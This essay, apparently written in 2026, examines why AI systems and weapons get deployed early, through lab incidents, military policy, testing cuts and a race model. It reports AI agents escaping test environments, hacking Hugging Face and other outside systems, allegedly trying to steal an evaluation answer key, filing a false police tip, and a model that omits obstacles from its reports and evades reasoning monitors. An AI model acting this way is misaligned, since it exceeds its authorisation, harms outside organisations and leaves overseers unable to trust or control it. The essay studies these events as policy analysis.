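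A letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and other state attorneys general said the agents had intended to steal an answer key and cheat on their safety evaluation. METR later judged that they had mainly been trying to find out how the evaluation would score them. In either case, the evaluation endangered another company.

Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it. This is the clearest sign of poor oversight, because the agents had been active for days. Alabama's attorney general opened an investigation into whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness" to ensure the safety of its products had broken consumer protection law, though opening an investigation does not establish that it had.

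OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and promised more isolated test environments, stronger controls on agents and more resources for intervening when they misbehave, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). These measures address poor isolation and monitoring, but they do not show why both were inadequate or whether a release date contributed.

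OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, published reports on the incident in August. METR examined the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, which helps to explain what they did. To connect the attack with a deadline, an investigator would also need OpenAI's test schedules and the messages in which managers decided how to supervise the tests.

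The employees' account suggests a connection between deadline pressure and weaker testing. They had warned about monitoring, and OpenAI then failed to notice an attack by its own agents. But the New York Times article does not say that this test was among those they had worried about. Better monitoring might have shortened the attack but not prevented the escape, which was a failure of isolation. Engineers can misjudge the security of a test environment even when they have plenty of time. Deadline pressure is therefore a plausible cause of the late discovery, but there is less reason to blame it for the escape.

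The test doesn't clearly meet the definition of premature deployment, because the agents were running in OpenAI's research environment rather than in internal or external deployment. The attack on Hugging Face could have happened even if the company had followed its release rules exactly. California has since raised in court the separate question of whether OpenAI broke its own rules on running tests.

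### Incidents at other developers

The New York Times reports that Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their most advanced AI escaped test environments and attacked outside systems without the companies' knowledge. Anthropic announced in July 2026 that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

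According to a headline linked from ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the testing firm Irregular set up test environments incorrectly, which led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. If that is right, haste at any one of these companies explains less of what happened, because Irregular could have made the same mistakes whether or not its client had a tight deadline.

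But a faulty setup explains only how the agents reached real systems. The attacks went unnoticed because monitoring failed. A developer can also check a contractor's environment before running a dangerous model in it, and skipping that check saves time. To decide whether haste contributed, an investigator would need to know what checks each company normally made and whether anyone shortened them for these tests.

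In November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites press reports that OpenAI's agents tried to hack a digital library at the University of New Mexico and gained access to an Australian government healthcare database. It also cites reports that Anthropic's models submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. The groups want a court to stop the companies from developing more advanced AI, so they have a reason to present the incidents as one problem. A false tip and a break-in may have different causes, and neither shows by itself that a company was hurrying.

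OpenAI has been involved in more known incidents than any other developer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee and critic of the company, blamed "very bad security" and sloppy training, though he thought other developers were not much better. That count also depends on how thoroughly a company searches its records and how much it discloses. In September OpenAI promised to err on the side of transparency about incidents "even when significance is uncertain," according to Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI*.

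If one company finds 80 of its 100 incidents, another finds 40 of its 200, and both publish everything they find, the company with fewer incidents looks twice as bad. A fair comparison would also have to account for how many tests each company ran, and how many of those tests gave agents tools that could affect outside systems.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Mint describes the case as the first by a state specifically over the cyberattacks. The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, and that the company's unsafe testing created a public nuisance, meaning a danger to a community or a large number of people.

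The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was the predictable result of an internal culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability." It also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning that it believes them to be true but does not claim first-hand knowledge.

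The complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own statements. The company told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI also said it learned of the Hugging Face attack from Hugging Face, days later. The state also alleges that agents reached non-public data on Australian government websites in June, before that attack, and that other agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

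These statements are better evidence of weak control than of the reason for it. For example, the state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had already escaped. If managers saw the signs and continued testing to protect a release date, that would strongly support the claim about culture. If staff never saw them, the monitoring was inadequate, but managers may not have knowingly chosen speed over safety.

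The state also objects that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while training and testing its models. Some tests require this, so it does not necessarily show recklessness. The stronger criticism is that OpenAI allegedly removed safeguards without adequate isolation and oversight, after assuring the public that it had strict controls. A court could judge that allegation by comparing the company's promises with its conduct, without first determining its managers' motives.

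Internal messages would be much more useful for judging the alleged culture. The state complains that OpenAI has answered its subpoenas with only public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications with outsiders. By that account, the company had not handed over the internal discussions that could show whether managers put a release date first. The emails described in The New York Times would be obvious documents to request.

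According to CBS News, Pusateri answered that the state seemed to be targeting OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers had found. He said the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand and correct the problem and had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. The state disputes his account of the company's cooperation, saying that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the incidents.

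The comparison with other developers is a serious objection to the claim about culture, because if companies with different leaders and habits had similar failures, a fault peculiar to OpenAI explains less. But they all compete in the same market, so they may also share a habit of moving too fast. The comparison is a weaker objection to the claim that OpenAI misled the public, because a company is responsible for its own promises whatever its competitors do. Even if the state proves that the whole company put speed first, that would not show that one unit persuaded reluctant leaders to hurry.

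No court has ruled on any of these allegations. The state wants OpenAI to test and develop its models safely, give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay up to $2,500 per defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named OpenAI organisations, the penalty would be up to $400,000, though a different way of counting could produce a much larger sum. A $400,000 penalty would give a company as large as OpenAI little reason to move a release date. A court order setting conditions for testing could delay a release directly, because staff would have to meet those conditions before running the tests.

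## Do armed forces rush AI into service or hold it back?

Armed forces buy frontier models too, and some use them to help choose targets. The history of earlier weapons doesn't show whether armed forces tend to adopt new systems too early or too late. In the 1940s and 1950s the US Air Force was slow to build long-range ballistic missiles, which threatened the role of its bomber pilots. Half a century later the United States fielded a defence against such missiles before testing it realistically.

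### Two missile programmes

Edmund Beard's *Developing the ICBM* (1976) examines why the US Air Force took so long to develop the intercontinental ballistic missile. The Air Force cancelled its main ICBM project in 1947 and gave the weapon high priority only in 1954, after pressure from civilian officials and outside scientists. Its leaders had made their careers in bombers, and during the same years they funded long-range cruise missiles, which flew much like uncrewed aircraft. Beard concluded that the United States could have had the ballistic missile considerably earlier.

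The generals also had a technical reason to wait. Early atomic warheads were heavy, and early missiles were likely to miss by miles. The hydrogen bomb, which American scientists first tested in 1952, led to a lighter warhead that could destroy its target even if the missile missed by a wide margin. A general who doubted the missile in 1947 may therefore have been right, although his doubts also suited his service.

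The United States hurried to deploy missile defences. In the White House's *National policy on Ballistic Missile Defense* (2002), President George W. Bush told the Defense Department to begin deploying a set of defences in 2004. Under the plan, which had no final design, the department would field some interceptors and sensors and improve them later, much as AI companies do under iterative deployment.

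Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon director of operational testing, which means testing weapons under realistic combat conditions, wrote in *Is Missile Defense on Target?* that the president's deadline had drastically changed the programme's priorities and lowered the standard for an acceptable system. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a campaign group, found that the Missile Defense Agency had cancelled four of the six intercept tests due before October 2004 since the announcement. The agency cited a shortage of missiles, among other reasons. According to the Arms Control Association, GAO warned that the agency was abandoning some sound development practices in its haste to meet the deadline.

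The Arms Control Association reported that in April 2004 the agency's director, Ronald Kadish, told senators that the odds of destroying the missiles he had in mind were "very high". Nobody had yet flown the operational booster rocket with the device meant to destroy a warhead. The agency first tried to do so on 15 December 2004, but the interceptor failed to launch, according to *The Pathetic State of National Missile Defense* (Isaacs, 2005). The agency blamed a "minor glitch" and went on installing ten interceptors in Alaska and California. Even if it was right about the glitch, Kadish had expressed great confidence without a flight test of the combined parts to support it.

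Whether the deployment was premature as defined here is less clear. A 1999 law had made it national policy to deploy an "effective" defence as soon as technologically possible. The agency had not shown that its system was effective, but the law did not specify which tests would demonstrate effectiveness.

The two cases suggest that a military service favours systems that enlarge its role and resists those that would replace it. Long-range missiles could replace bomber crews, whereas missile defence was the Missile Defense Agency's entire purpose. But this pattern doesn't explain who began the rush to deploy in 2002. Bush had already directed the country to deploy defences as early as possible, and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld proposed how to do it that August. Unlike President Johnson, who had doubts about deploying Sentinel, Bush didn't need to be persuaded.

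### Drones that replace pilots and drones that help soldiers

In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, former Army aviation officer Jake Steckler describes a more recent case that fits the rule. The Army first used the Shadow drone to gather intelligence for ground brigades, then moved it to aviation units, whose Apache helicopter crews were to work with it. A former Shadow operator told Steckler that infantry units had considered the drone a "valued asset", while aviation units considered it "just a liability".

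The aviators also had practical complaints. The Shadow drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that an Apache could. Poor links with the cockpit gave busy crews another fault to deal with. These complaints could explain the aviators' dislike of the drone even if no pilot feared for his job. The case would be stronger evidence for the rule if the drone had worked well with the Apache and the aviators had still rejected it.

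Armed services do not always control which systems they keep. Steckler reports that the Air Force has tried for over a decade to retire another drone, the Global Hawk, and spend the money on one better able to withstand enemy jamming. Congressional committees repeatedly refused because they disliked the service's plans for replacing it. Lawmakers from both parties also lobbied for years to keep building the Littoral Combat Ship, a troubled class of warship, to protect thousands of manufacturing jobs. In both cases, politicians pressed to keep an old system rather than to rush a new one into service.

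### Orders to deploy within 30 days

Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, set out the current policy on AI in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". Hegseth told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", where a model's behaviour does not fully match what its makers or users intend.

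He ordered the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with suppliers to have the latest models ready for deployment within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this schedule is to be a primary criterion for buying models. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only after two months, so 30 days may be too short to find everything that matters. The department could start testing earlier if a company gave it access before public release. It would still have to test for military uses, because a company's tests of a public chatbot are weak evidence of how the model would perform when helping to plan an attack.

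Hegseth listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to be removed, along with contracting, hiring and the security approvals that software needs to run on military networks. He told the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a Barrier Removal Board that would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not set by statute. In a later speech, he said the department now treated such barriers as operational risks and was "blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

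The board cannot cancel a test that Congress requires. But if it waives one of the Pentagon's own tests, deploying the system without that test is not premature under the strict definition, because the requirement no longer applies.

The memorandum also changes the incentives for speed inside the department. Each of seven leading projects has a single accountable leader, who must report progress every month and demonstrate results within six months. Every military department, combatant command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects, which the Chief Digital and AI Office then ranks by speed and impact. Future funding is to depend mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions. Officials will also review funding for exercises that do not use AI meaningfully.

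If the economists' model of unmeasured work is right, staff judged this way will look less hard for faults that would delay a system, though a measure of mission impact could capture some failures. Here the leader's order came first and gave the units an interest in early deployment. Someone who later found project leaders pressing for speed could easily think the policy had started with them.

President Trump reinforced the policy on 5 June 2026 with a memorandum on AI in national security. In the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration promised to speed up adoption while ensuring that systems in use were robust and controllable. The memorandum also ordered an update of the Pentagon's main directive on autonomous weapons, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026). The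 existing directive requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Steckler notes that this wording leaves much open to interpretation.

### Cuts to the testing office

Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983, after failures such as an anti-aircraft gun that did badly in its tests. The office oversees realistic testing by the services and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. It has experience of giving a service unwelcome findings, as when its director criticised the Marine Corps' trial of the F-35 in 2015.

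Hegseth's order of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

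The size of the cut depends on what one counts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) compares authorised posts, some of which were vacant. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also reports how many of those posts were filled. A defence official gave DefenseScoop a lower figure for the civilians working there.

| What was counted | Before the order | After the order | Reduction |
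|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian posts (GAO) | 126 | 30 | 76% |
| Filled civilian posts (Breaking Defense) | 106 | at most 30 | at least 72% |
| Posts listed by area of work (GAO) | 89 | 30 in June 2025, 45 in January 2026 | 66%, then 49% |
| Civilians employed (DefenseScoop) | 82 | at most 30 | at least 63% |

By any of these counts the office lost more than half its civilians at first, though it seems to have regained some posts since. The number of programmes it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Its staffing has still gone from about one post for every two programmes (126 for 265) to about one for every four (45 for 173).

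Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, including some in fields they did not know well. They said this made it more likely that troops would receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, but that the office had less capacity to oversee testing. Much of the detail comes from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs and who had reason to stress the damage, but the growth in work per post does not depend on their opinion.

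The cut also affected the office's ability to challenge the services. A letter to Hegseth from members of Congress, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes GAO's finding that the office's senior civilians had put it "on more equal standing" with the military leaders of weapons programmes. Hegseth's order allowed the office at most one civilian of that rank. A tester without rank or staff may struggle to stop a general's programme even with the legal right to object, as the theory of bureaucratic politics would suggest.

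Some programmes may avoid the office's oversight. The Pentagon has a faster route for developing weapons, called the middle tier of acquisition, and testers told GAO they worried that the services could use it to avoid certain tests. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to the letter. Most of them therefore lacked its oversight, but this doesn't show that any service chose the route for that reason.

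In 2021 the Pentagon issued further guidelines for AI projects, which include monitoring systems in use. For a report in October 2026, GAO surveyed officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four officials said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Six had identified risks in operational use, which may reflect careful review rather than recklessness. The sample was small, and some projects were at an early stage.

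The guidelines are also not binding, so a project that ignores them is not premature under the strict definition. The division that helps staff apply them had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

### Is the greater danger delay or haste?

Steckler counts testing among eight barriers to the military's adoption of AI. The others are technical problems, cultural inertia, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, the difficulty of fitting new systems into existing units, and the time people take to approve their use. Ukraine, by contrast, used to take one to two years to approve drones and now takes as little as two weeks. One soldier there told Steckler that they "simply stop using" a new system if it goes wrong.

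Deploying a weapon before it is fully tested can be sensible for cheap drones because they soon become obsolete. Suppose an untested design has a 50% chance of working, and six months of testing would raise the chance to 90%. If the enemy will learn to jam the design eight months from now, deploying it immediately gives an expected four months of useful service, while testing it first gives only 1.8 months. With the same odds and testing time, a fighter aircraft that would stay in service for 30 years gives an expected 15 years of useful service if deployed immediately and more than 26 if tested first. These figures leave out deaths caused by faulty weapons, which strengthen the case for testing, and deaths that occur while forces wait for a better weapon, which weaken it.

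Rushing development does not always save time either. Lockheed received the contract for THAAD, an American missile defence system, in 1992 and began testing it in 1995. After years of failed tests, Lockheed told Congress that rushed development and poor quality control were to blame. The first THAAD entered service only in 2008. Steckler therefore wants the Pentagon to modernise its testing rather than eliminate it. GAO had similarly recommended in December 2025 that the Pentagon involve testers earlier and test in repeated small rounds.

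Steckler also argues that people will not use a system they don't trust. In 2024, while the US Navy was fighting the Houthis in Yemen, a warship captain delayed an AI-based software update because he was unsure about using it in combat. His crew would have suffered if the update had failed. An official in Washington who is judged on how quickly units adopt AI has much less to lose from a failure at sea.

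In *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* (2026), Scott Sullivan, a law professor at the US Military Academy, argues that the pressures that usually slow the adoption of a new technology are weak in the armed forces, for three reasons. Commanders value even a small advantage over an enemy, so they have a motive to use AI early. When a system fails, much of the harm falls on taxpayers, who pay for weapons that don't work, and on civilians in the war zone. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding and correcting mistakes, whereas a judge soon notices when a chatbot has invented a legal precedent.

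His account fits software for choosing targets better than it fits drones. Maven, a targeting system made by Palantir, originally relied on computer vision to find objects in images. According to an official whom Steckler cites, this increased the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. If 50 officers each spent 12 hours a day checking targets, they could give each target six hours at 100 a day, but only about seven minutes at 5,000. A system that passed every test at the slower pace could still become dangerous at the faster one, because the officers would have less time to catch its errors.

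In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have lowered safety standards by using talk of an arms race with China to justify risks that older safety engineering would have ruled out. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the analysis of such risks, proposed that nuclear power should cause no more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers can test a design against that limit, though a society may reject it as too lax. Hegseth's comparison of the danger of moving slowly with the danger of imperfect alignment has no such limit, so it is hard to imagine a test result that would contradict it.

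One supplier's history makes this explanation less convincing. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out because the company insisted on restricting the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In this dispute, the Pentagon wanted fewer limits than the technologists did. Trump's June memorandum, according to Crowell & Moring, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Other companies were more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with eight suppliers for its classified networks, as ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports.

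Steckler and Sullivan disagree less than they seem to, because the same armed force can adopt software too quickly and autonomous drones too slowly. A commercial model can reach three million staff through an existing network, and an order from the top may be enough to get it there. An autonomous drone needs new hardware, trained operators and a unit willing to change how it fights. This difference fits the rule about roles, since software that helps staff threatens fewer careers than a drone that replaces pilots, but the greater technical difficulty of drones could also explain it.

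### Who asked for particular systems?

Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is the closest thing to a named advocate in the United States. "Speed defines victory in the AI era," he said when the strategy appeared, according to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* links both the strategy and the planned use of Grok, xAI's model, to his encouragement. His office also gained from the policy, because it runs the Barrier Removal Board and hears appeals when another office refuses to share data. That gain is consistent with his office having pressed for the strategy, but also with Hegseth having decided on speed and needed someone to enforce it. No public record shows what Michael recommended before Hegseth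 signed.

The evidence of which command used a system is better than the evidence of which command asked for it. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, report that Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used Claude through Maven in the war with Iran. Sullivan notes that the military reportedly did so less than a day after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a security risk. The command may have valued Claude too highly to give it up, or it may have been unable to replace part of its software so quickly.

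In 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic separate contracts worth up to $200 million each. The contracts give each company a motive to press for wide and early use, but they do not show that any did. In their letter of August 2026, the members of Congress asked Hegseth whether the services or defence companies had helped choose which programmes left the testing office's oversight. If they did, a list of who took part and what they asked for would be direct evidence that units and contractors weakened a review.

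Brave1, a Ukrainian government-backed organisation that supports defence technology, is a clearer example of a body that openly promotes early use. Its "Test in Ukraine" programme invites foreign companies to try their weapons at the front. Sullivan reports that Brave1's head has advertised that companies need not "wait months for testing permits". Brave1 has an organisational interest in early use, because its task is to bring new technology to the front and every company that comes adds to its work. But it did not have to overcome reluctant leaders, since Ukraine's government was fighting an invasion and had its own reasons to shorten testing.

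Less is known about Israel. Sullivan reports that two AI tools, Lavender and Habsora, helped the Israeli military go from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Outsiders dispute the tools' accuracy but cannot check it because they have no access to the military's data. Sullivan does not say which unit asked for the tools or what review they passed, so attributing their use to a unit's ambitions would be guesswork.

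The United States keeps some of the same facts secret. Hegseth's strategy has a classified annex covering special projects, and by the end of July 2026 the testing office had removed its unclassified annual reports from its website. Outsiders can read the order to move quickly and count the remaining testers, but they can only infer which commands asked for a particular model, what the testers found and whether anyone overruled them.

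## Does the pressure come from units, leaders or competitors?

Hegseth ordered his department to adopt AI quickly and called military AI a race, so an observer could attribute the haste to the leader or to the competition. Haste at AI companies is hard to attribute for the same reason. But the explanations lead to different predictions about who acts first, what leaders know and when launches happen.

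If the pressure comes from units, a product team or research group asks for an early launch date before the leader has settled on one. The leader hears about the risks late or in softened form. Outcomes also depend on how much power each unit has, so a company that gives its safety staff more authority should delay more launches even if its competitors stay the same.

If the pressure to deploy early comes from leaders, they set the date themselves and go ahead even though they know enough to wait. Staff complain about the date instead of proposing it, and the pressure ends when the leader leaves or changes her mind. Krasner would expect this pattern, since he thought presidents usually get the policy they want.

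If the pressure to deploy early comes from competitors, we should see companies with different leaders and structures behave alike. We should also see them launch soon after their rivals do, and take more time when they have a comfortable lead.

Launch dates alone are weak evidence that the pressure comes from competitors, because the industry has so many launches and major events. If rivals have one every two weeks, half of all days fall within three days of one. A company that chose its dates at random would often seem to be responding to a rival.

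### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out the competitive explanation mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams try to build the first very powerful AI, and the race goes as follows:

- Chance gives each team a capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, μ.
- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
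- Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins.
- The winner's AI is safe with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.
- A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely.

The number e measures the teams' enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability matters more to winning than cutting precautions does.

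Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and that there are n teams with the same safety level. A team that lowers its own level by a small amount, d, raises its chance of winning by d/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth e × s to it. But the team was already going to win one race in n, and in those races it has made a disaster more likely by d. The gain and the loss balance when

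s = μ / (n × e)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. At that level no team can do better by changing its precautions alone.

If each team knows only its own capability c, it chooses a safety level s = c / (1 + e × (n − 1)), so weaker teams take fewer precautions. If every team knows every team's capability, the strongest team wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second-strongest team divided by e. The table applies these formulas with μ = 1.

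| Teams | Enmity | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if all know all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More teams and more enmity between them generally make a disaster more likely. Risk also rises when each team knows its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak has to cut precautions to have any chance, and this pushes stronger teams to cut theirs. Knowing rivals' capabilities as well can remove part of this added risk, since a team that sees it is far ahead can be more careful. When enmity is very low and each team knows only its own capability, however, an extra team can slightly reduce the risk, because the best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two.

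AI companies know a good deal about one another's released models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for instance, advertised OpenAI's new model as 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Companies know much less about one another's unreleased models and unfinished safety work.

The model treats each company as one actor that deliberately chooses a safety level, s. A company whose product team hid a bad test result could have the same low s as a company whose chief executive ignored one. The model therefore explains why competition rewards haste, but not who inside a company acts on that reward. It also describes a single race with one winner, whereas real companies release AI systems every few months and can withdraw some of them.

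### Systems that companies held back

Delayed and withheld systems are a useful comparison because the same companies resisted commercial pressure, at least for a time.

The oldest case is Google's chatbot Meena, which the company's researchers described in January 2020 but Google did not release. Two of its creators, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, wanted to show it to the public and build it into Google's voice assistant. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that executives had repeatedly turned them down, saying at least once that the program did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. The two men left in 2021 and founded the chatbot company Character.AI.

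A group of Google researchers wanted to release a chatbot early, but their leaders were reluctant and held it back. Within weeks of OpenAI releasing ChatGPT, Google's leaders were hurrying to release a chatbot. Google had largely the same executives and reviewers before and after, so competition is the best explanation of the change. Its earlier caution may not have been mainly about safety, though. According to CNBC, Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff in December 2022 that the company had more reputation to lose than a small start-up. A chatbot could also have drawn users away from Google's search engine, which earned most of its money.

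Companies held back more systems in 2026, for various reasons.

| Company and system | Who is known to have objected | What came first | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, dialogue models (2020–22) | Executives, against the wishes of some researchers | No known incident | Two leading researchers left, and a rival launched first |
| Anthropic, Claude Mythos (April 2026) | Nobody named | No known incident | General sales of its most capable model |
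| OpenAI, training (August 2026) | Nobody named | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks of some model development |
| OpenAI, training (September 2026) | Nobody named | More incidents involving its agents | A short halt to training its most capable models |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra (September 2026) | OpenAI's researchers | The same series of incidents | Nearly two months without a new top model |
| Meta, Muse (2026) | Nobody named | Unknown | Unknown |
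| Anthropic, training of a new base model (2026) | Nobody named | Unknown | More than a month |

Nolan (2026), in *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, describes Mythos as the first model that Anthropic publicly considered too risky for general release. The company was reportedly preparing for its IPO at the time. Withholding a model can also attract customers and investors, because it suggests that the model is unusually powerful. Critics accuse Anthropic of "doom marketing", according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026).

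OpenAI's pauses each came after something had gone wrong. The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company stopped some model development for two weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. In September it paused training of its most capable systems. The Press Trust of India linked this pause to an agent that had got around limits on its internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites. OpenAI resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

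The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is more informative because we know who objected. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held the model back over concerns its own researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

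The delay had a commercial cost for OpenAI because Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5, which Zvi Mowshowitz considered clearly the best model available during those weeks. But OpenAI still had a new product to sell, GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model of the same generation. It also had a reason to look careful when it announced the delay, because AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day.

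Less is known about Meta. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had said safety and security concerns delayed Muse, while implying that the industry did not need to slow down. A company may prefer to blame safety when a product is late for ordinary reasons, and outsiders would need Meta's internal test results to tell whether that happened here.

### The terms on which GPT-6.2 Astra followed

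OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. OpenAI cut the model's API price by 20% and promoted the model mainly on performance and cost.

Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* goes through the system card, in which OpenAI rated the model Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It was also the first model OpenAI released to outsiders with a High rating for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet, and it used similar controls for its own staff.

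In most tests of its behaviour, GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI found that users could get past its refusals more easily, and changed which high-risk requests it would refuse. Mowshowitz thought the change only partly solved the problem.

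According to Bloomberg, OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users. On at least one measure of this, GPT-6.2 Astra did worse than GPT-6 Astra, the model it replaced. This does not necessarily mean that OpenAI lowered its standard, because the card does not compare the new model with the shelved one. The other reason for the delay, that the model did not reliably stay within its authorisation, was probably more serious. Publishing the shelved model's scores on the same tests would show how much OpenAI had improved the model in two months.

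Nothing in the card suggests that OpenAI left its review unfinished, so the release was not premature as defined here. Competitive pressure could explain the timing, but the team may also have simply released the model once it was ready.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause development if its models outran its ability to keep them safe. Version 3.0 of its policy, published in February 2026, contained no such promise. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a critical blog post, the company replaced the promise with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

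Anthropic gave competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that stopped would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone.

Whether this argument is right depends on how rivals respond. In an invented example, a careful company has a 30% chance of building the first very powerful AI, and its AI would have a 90% chance of being safe. Its rivals' AI would have a 60% chance. If the careful company stays in the race, the overall chance of a safe result is 69%, and if it leaves, the chance is 60%. But if its presence makes the rivals hurry and lowers the chance that their AI is safe to 45%, the overall chance falls to about 59%, so leaving would have been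 better. Anthropic's argument leaves out this effect on rivals, which is the central danger in the race model.

The new condition about a lead closely resembles one of the model's results. When all teams know one another's capabilities, the front-runner takes precautions in proportion to its lead. But Anthropic already had powerful rivals when it made its promise, ten months after the release of ChatGPT. Its own stake had grown much more than the competition had by April 2026, when its valuation was about $380 billion, up from around $4 billion in 2023 by Tech Trenches' figure. A leader who wanted to keep going for commercial reasons would have made the same public argument.

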